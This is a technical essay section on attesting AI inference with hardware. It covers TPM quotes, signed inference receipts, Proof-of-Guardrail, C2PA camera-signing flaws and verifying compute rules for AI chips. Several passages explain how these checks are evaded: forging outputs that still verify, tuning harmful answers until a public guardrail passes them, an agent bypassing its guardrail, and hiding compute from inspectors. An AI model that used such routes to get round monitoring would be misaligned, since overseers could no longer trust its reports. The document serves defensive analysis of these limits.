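*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a draft standard for signed records of AI outputs, defines three ways to hash a model. One hashes a single file of weights. Another joins several files end to end and hashes the result, which hides where one file stops and the next begins, so files containing "12" and "3" give the same hash as files containing "1" and "23". The third avoids this by listing a separate hash for each file. The list can include configuration files, so this method suits the camera best.

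### Binding an output to a quote

Sokolov's experiment with a software TPM also tested a way to tie an AI system's output to a quote. The TPM signs a value that the verifier supplies, normally the nonce. Sokolov combined the nonce with the hash of a record, in which an AI agent's software states who authorised an action and what the outcome was. The combination could look like this:

value = H(nonce ‖ H(record))

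For the camera, the record would be the hour's count. If someone replaces the count afterwards, the verifier calculates a different value from the one the TPM signed. Besides the three checks described earlier, Sokolov tried to pass off a false record:

| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| approved state and fresh nonce | attested |
| changed model measurement | contested, because a register has the wrong value |
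| old quote sent in answer to a new nonce | expired |
| false record sent with a genuine quote | rejected, because the signature doesn't cover it |

The test used an invented agent record, an emulated TPM and a stand-in for the model measurement. Sokolov leaves testing on real hardware to a later study.

Even on real hardware, a TPM signs whatever value it receives in this field. An intruder with root on the camera can invent a count, hash it with the operator's nonce and ask the fTPM for a quote. The registers still hold the approved values from start-up, so the verdict is "attested". The binding therefore shows that the camera signed O while its registers held those values, but not that M calculated O.

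The operator could rerun M on saved pictures and compare the counts. Sokolov warns that a rerun may give a different answer even if nobody cheated, because some models choose their outputs partly at random and graphics processors can add numbers in a different order. A small tolerance would probably be enough for a vehicle count, but a device running a language model would also have to record the state of its random number generator.

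A stronger approach gives the signing key only to the program that computes the output. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) does this on cloud servers. A protected program creates a key pair when it starts, has the hardware include the public key in its quote, and signs its results with the private key. Anyone who has the quote can check a result, even after the program has ended.

FlexServe signs each request and response for a similar purpose on an Arm board. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) presents a design for Arm microcontrollers that makes a neural network's execution verifiable without adding the inference code to the secure world's trusted software. The street camera has neither safeguard. M runs under Linux on the graphics processor, and an intruder with root can also reach any key that the counting program can use.

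### What "at this time" can mean

If the operator sends a nonce at 12:00:00 and receives the signed count at 12:00:04, the camera signed the count within those four seconds, but M could have produced it earlier. Only the operator knows when the nonce was sent, so a court would have to trust the operator's account of that time.

An outside timestamp helps with the second problem. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a system that signs the hashes of its input and output together with a timestamp from an independent authority. The camera's operator could have such an authority timestamp the hash of each signed count. A court could then confirm that the count existed by that time, but not how long before then M had made it.

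A program has to record some facts about a computation while it runs, because nobody can recover them from the finished result. Akkus and Rimac give location and energy use as examples, and leave the question of how accurately the program can record them to future work.

### Receipts for single inferences

Tsyrulnikov's draft, which its author submitted to the IETF in July 2026, proposes a common format for this kind of evidence. An *inference receipt* is a signed record of one request to one model. It has 16 required fields and usually takes up less than a kilobyte. The signature covers every field, but a recipient can check some of them much better than others:

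| Field | How a recipient can check it |
|---|---|
| hash of the model | compare it with the approved model's hash |
| hashes of the request and response | recalculate them from copies of both |
| nonce, if there is one | compare it with the number sent, which only the sender can do |
| hardware measurements | compare them with a separately verified attestation document |
| time, sequence number, model name, security mode | no independent check |

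The last row contains only the program's own statements. A dishonest program can also write "production" in the security field, so the draft forbids recipients from treating that word as evidence of security. They may use the field only to reject receipts marked "evaluation". The IETF group removed a similar field from its general token format before publication, because a device's statement about its own security does not prove that the device is secure.

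The request and response hashes identify two pieces of data, but they don't establish that the model produced the response from the request. To accept that claim, the recipient has to trust the program that signed the receipt, which means someone must have examined the code identified by the hardware measurements. According to the draft, a receipt doesn't establish when the inference took place, even if the program is trustworthy and the hardware is sound. The attestation usually dates from the program's start, and the time in the receipt comes from a clock that the program can misreport.

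*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes three signed statements. One identifies the model, another fixes the inputs before the computation begins, and the last ties the model, inputs and instructions to the output. When several parties contribute data, fixing the inputs first prevents any of them from changing its contribution after seeing the result.

The street camera can't issue a valid AIR receipt. The AIR draft covers only Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and Intel's TDX, which protect programs on cloud servers, and recipients are supposed to reject receipts from any other platform. A receipt also doesn't cover the security of a graphics processor. Someone could write a version for TrustZone, but on a Jetson the evidence still wouldn't cover the graphics processor, which does most of the computation.

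### Proof-of-Guardrail

The operator wants to know that the filter processed the pictures behind this particular output. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) address the same question for online AI agents in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. A *guardrail* is a program that checks an agent's messages or actions and blocks those that break a rule. Users normally have only the developer's word that the guardrail is running, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent.

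The proposed system works as follows:

1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail into a wrapper program and starts it in a protected environment on a cloud server.
2. The hardware measures the wrapper, including the guardrail.
3. The developer loads the private agent, whose inputs, outputs and tool calls all pass through the wrapper.
4. For each answer, the hardware signs the measurement together with a hash of the user's message and the answer.
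5. The user builds the wrapper from its public source code, calculates the expected measurement and compares the two.

In tests, the check detected a changed line in the guardrail in all 10 attempts, as well as all 100 altered attestations and all 100 altered answers. The protected environment made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and each attestation took about a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one. That price might suit a financial adviser's chatbot better than a free chatbot.

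Jin and colleagues warn that their proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". A guardrail can run exactly as promised and still miss unsafe content. Llama Guard 3, one of the two guardrails they used, caught 54% of the unsafe content in their test. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also test harmful answers on a private copy until some get through, then publish those answers with a valid proof.

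The agent itself is also unmeasured. If it can run commands inside the protected environment, it may be able to bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest that developers load only text instructions, not executable code. In their set-up, the wrapper sent content to Llama Guard through an external online service. The proof covered the code that made the request but not the model that answered it, so users had to decide whether to trust the service.

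The camera's filter has similar limits. A measurement can identify the approved blurring program, but that program may miss a face in bad light. A dishonest maker could also have the counting program hide faces in data that the filter doesn't recognise as a picture.

### Signing cameras and real inputs

Even a perfect record of a computation does not show whether its input was genuine. For example, several camera makers now sell models that sign each picture under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), so that an editor can check where the picture came from and who has changed it. The hardware key shows which device signed the picture, but not that the scene was real.

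Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III with firmware released on 27 August 2025. The photographer Adam Horshack soon found a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one. The Z6III would accept a picture from a camera without a certificate and sign the result. Horshack later got a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Later that month, it emailed registered users to say that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, and that the credentials on the affected pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reproduced the email.

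A flaw let a genuine camera running Nikon's own firmware sign a picture its sensor hadn't taken. Nobody had stolen a key. Honest photographers also lost proof that their pictures were authentic, because Nikon had no way to revoke only the signatures on false pictures.

The revocation was also slow to take effect. A camera that never connected to Nikon's service could keep signing, and Nikon's manual says it would still show a revoked certificate as valid. Common checking tools didn't look for revoked certificates by default, so they accepted the pug picture until Horshack turned that check on.

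An attacker can also replace the picture before the camera's software receives it. Jang (2025), in *Signing Right Away*, explains that the usual link between an image sensor and the main processor, MIPI CSI-2, has no encryption or authentication. Shops sell adapters that convert a computer's video output into this format. If the street camera uses such a link, the contractor could unplug the sensor and connect, through one of these adapters, a laptop playing footage of a quiet afternoon. The boot measurements, M and the filter would all still be genuine.

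Jang proposes to close this gap by first having the sensor and processor prove their identities to each other. The sensor then encrypts each frame and adds a message authentication code and a number that never repeats, so that nobody can alter a frame or insert an old one. The secure world decrypts the frames, prepares the picture and signs it. An industry group has standardised similar protection for the link between sensor and processor, mainly for cars, but that protection doesn't produce a signature that an outsider can check.

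For the street camera, this would require a new sensor and a lot of image processing in the secure world. In a simpler version, the secure world could sign only a hash of each frame before passing the frame to Linux. The operator could ask for a few signed frames and recount the vehicles. But only the unblurred frames would match their hashes, so sharing them would defeat the purpose of the filter unless someone trustworthy did the recount.

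Jang's chain of evidence begins when light reaches the sensor, so it cannot distinguish real traffic from traffic shown on a screen in front of the lens. To check that the traffic is real, the operator needs a source outside the camera, such as a road sensor or a person who counts vehicles for an hour on an unannounced day.

### Missing records and work done elsewhere

A contractor can make a junction look quiet by leaving out the records from its busiest hours. Every remaining record will still have a valid signature.

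Numbering the records helps the operator detect missing ones. If the operator receives 41, 42 and 44, then 43 is missing. But if the contractor withholds everything after 44 and restarts the camera, a simple counter begins again at 1, as the sequence number in Tsyrulnikov's receipts does, and the operator sees no gap. The maker should therefore keep the counter in replay-protected storage, where it survives a restart. The street camera is also due to send the operator 24 counts a day, so a missing count is obvious.

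An AI agent that acts only on request has no such schedule. A public log can give its records an independent time and order, but Tsyrulnikov points out that it can't detect a record nobody submitted. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that an agent calls, for example to make a payment, signs a receipt with the time, the result, and hashes of the request and answer. The service then encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner. The agent's software can't forge these receipts, but services that don't take part produce none.

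The premise that no other device did the work is harder to establish. The contractor could run a different model on a laptop, pass its count to the genuine camera and have the fTPM sign it. Tying the quote to the network connection doesn't help, because the genuine camera still sends the count. Only a signing key that belongs to the protected program running M would rule this out.

Evidence that M ran also does not rule out other programs. The contractor might also run face recognition on the same camera and sell the results. The manufacturer can make this difficult by allowing only signed programs to run, but an intruder who controls the kernel can remove that restriction without changing the boot measurements.

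### Using hardware to verify rules for AI

Several proposals would use similar evidence to check whether companies and states follow rules for AI. They mostly concern powerful chips in data centres, where the central question becomes what else a machine is doing.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a small "guarantee processor" and a tamper-proof enclosure to each AI chip. The processor would monitor how the owner uses the chip and could enforce rules, such as a limit on the computation used to train a model. Depending on the agreement, the owner alone or a group of states could change the rules. Petrie and Aarne argue that AI companies and governments need a way to prove what they are doing without revealing how their models work. A cloud company might do the checking within one country, but rival states may have no inspector they all trust with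 the access it requires.

In their preferred design, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through the guarantee processor, so nobody has to trust the chip's own reports. They estimate that chips with built-in guarantee hardware would need 3.7 to 7.9 years, from when a manufacturer starts work, to displace older ones in leading AI development. A firmware update would be faster but would inherit any physical weaknesses in the existing chips.

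The other approach uses protected environments that cloud processors already offer. Gloria Z suggests that AI companies could run safety filters and activity logs inside them, so an auditor could confirm, without reading anyone's conversations, that every request passes through the filter. Companies already use these environments to sell private AI services, so they have a commercial reason to fix the flaws. Gloria Z presents this approach as an alternative to mass surveillance in the name of safety.

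Critics point out that the party under inspection owns the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects to calling a device "tamper-proof" without saying against whom, because a company that edits firmware is a very different opponent from a state with a chip laboratory. It quotes a RAND report's warning that the security features of current AI chips "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

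*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of independent security blocks into each chip, so that defeating one of them achieves little. The design is for future chips and would not protect those that owners already have.

Gloria Z shares several of these doubts. Anyone who can certify a chip's key can produce a false report without having the chip, so a state would have to trust chip companies based in a rival country. The essay calls this the biggest open question.

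Undeclared work is the other large gap. An attested program can describe itself accurately while a second program on the same machine trains a forbidden model. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, and hides 1% of its capacity:

100 chips × 10^15 operations per second = 10^17 operations per second

10^24 operations ÷ 10^17 operations per second = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

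In under four months, the hidden share would reach 10^24 operations, the strict training threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Inspectors could compare the declared work with the centre's electricity use and network traffic, or repeat randomly chosen computations. It is unknown whether these checks can reliably expose a missing 1%. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that hardware attestation works best alongside institutions and other cryptographic methods. This seems right because an inspector can look for machines that no attestation covers.

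A rule for edge devices, such as one allowing a delivery robot to run only approved models, would be easier to check in one respect, because the regulator would know which robot and models to ask about. But the robot's owner can take it apart in private, and a Jetson has neither a sealed enclosure nor a separate processor that monitors its workload.

### What the operator can claim

The table assumes that nobody has extracted the camera's keys and that the operator has correct reference values.

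| Claim | Supported? | Reason or requirement |
|---|---|---|
| This camera's fTPM signed the quote after the operator sent the nonce | yes | the signature covers the nonce |
| The camera started the approved OP-TEE and UEFI | yes | secure boot and measured boot both have to work |
| The camera loaded the approved model and filter | with added engineering | measure both, with all their settings |
| The camera signed O while its registers held the approved values | with added engineering | include O's hash in the quote |
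| M produced O from a particular input | with added engineering | run M in a protected program that alone can use the signing key |
| O existed by a certain time | with added engineering | get a timestamp from an outside authority |
| The pictures came from the camera's own sensor | with added engineering | authenticate the sensor and protect its link to the processor |
| The operator has every hourly count | with added engineering | use a counter that survives restarts and a fixed schedule |
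| Nobody has altered the running software | no | the boot registers don't record changes in memory |
| The filter blurred every face, and M counted correctly | no | a hash identifies a program but doesn't measure its quality |
| The scene in front of the lens was real | no | the sensor also records a screen |
| No other device or program processed the same pictures | no | the evidence covers only what the camera measured |
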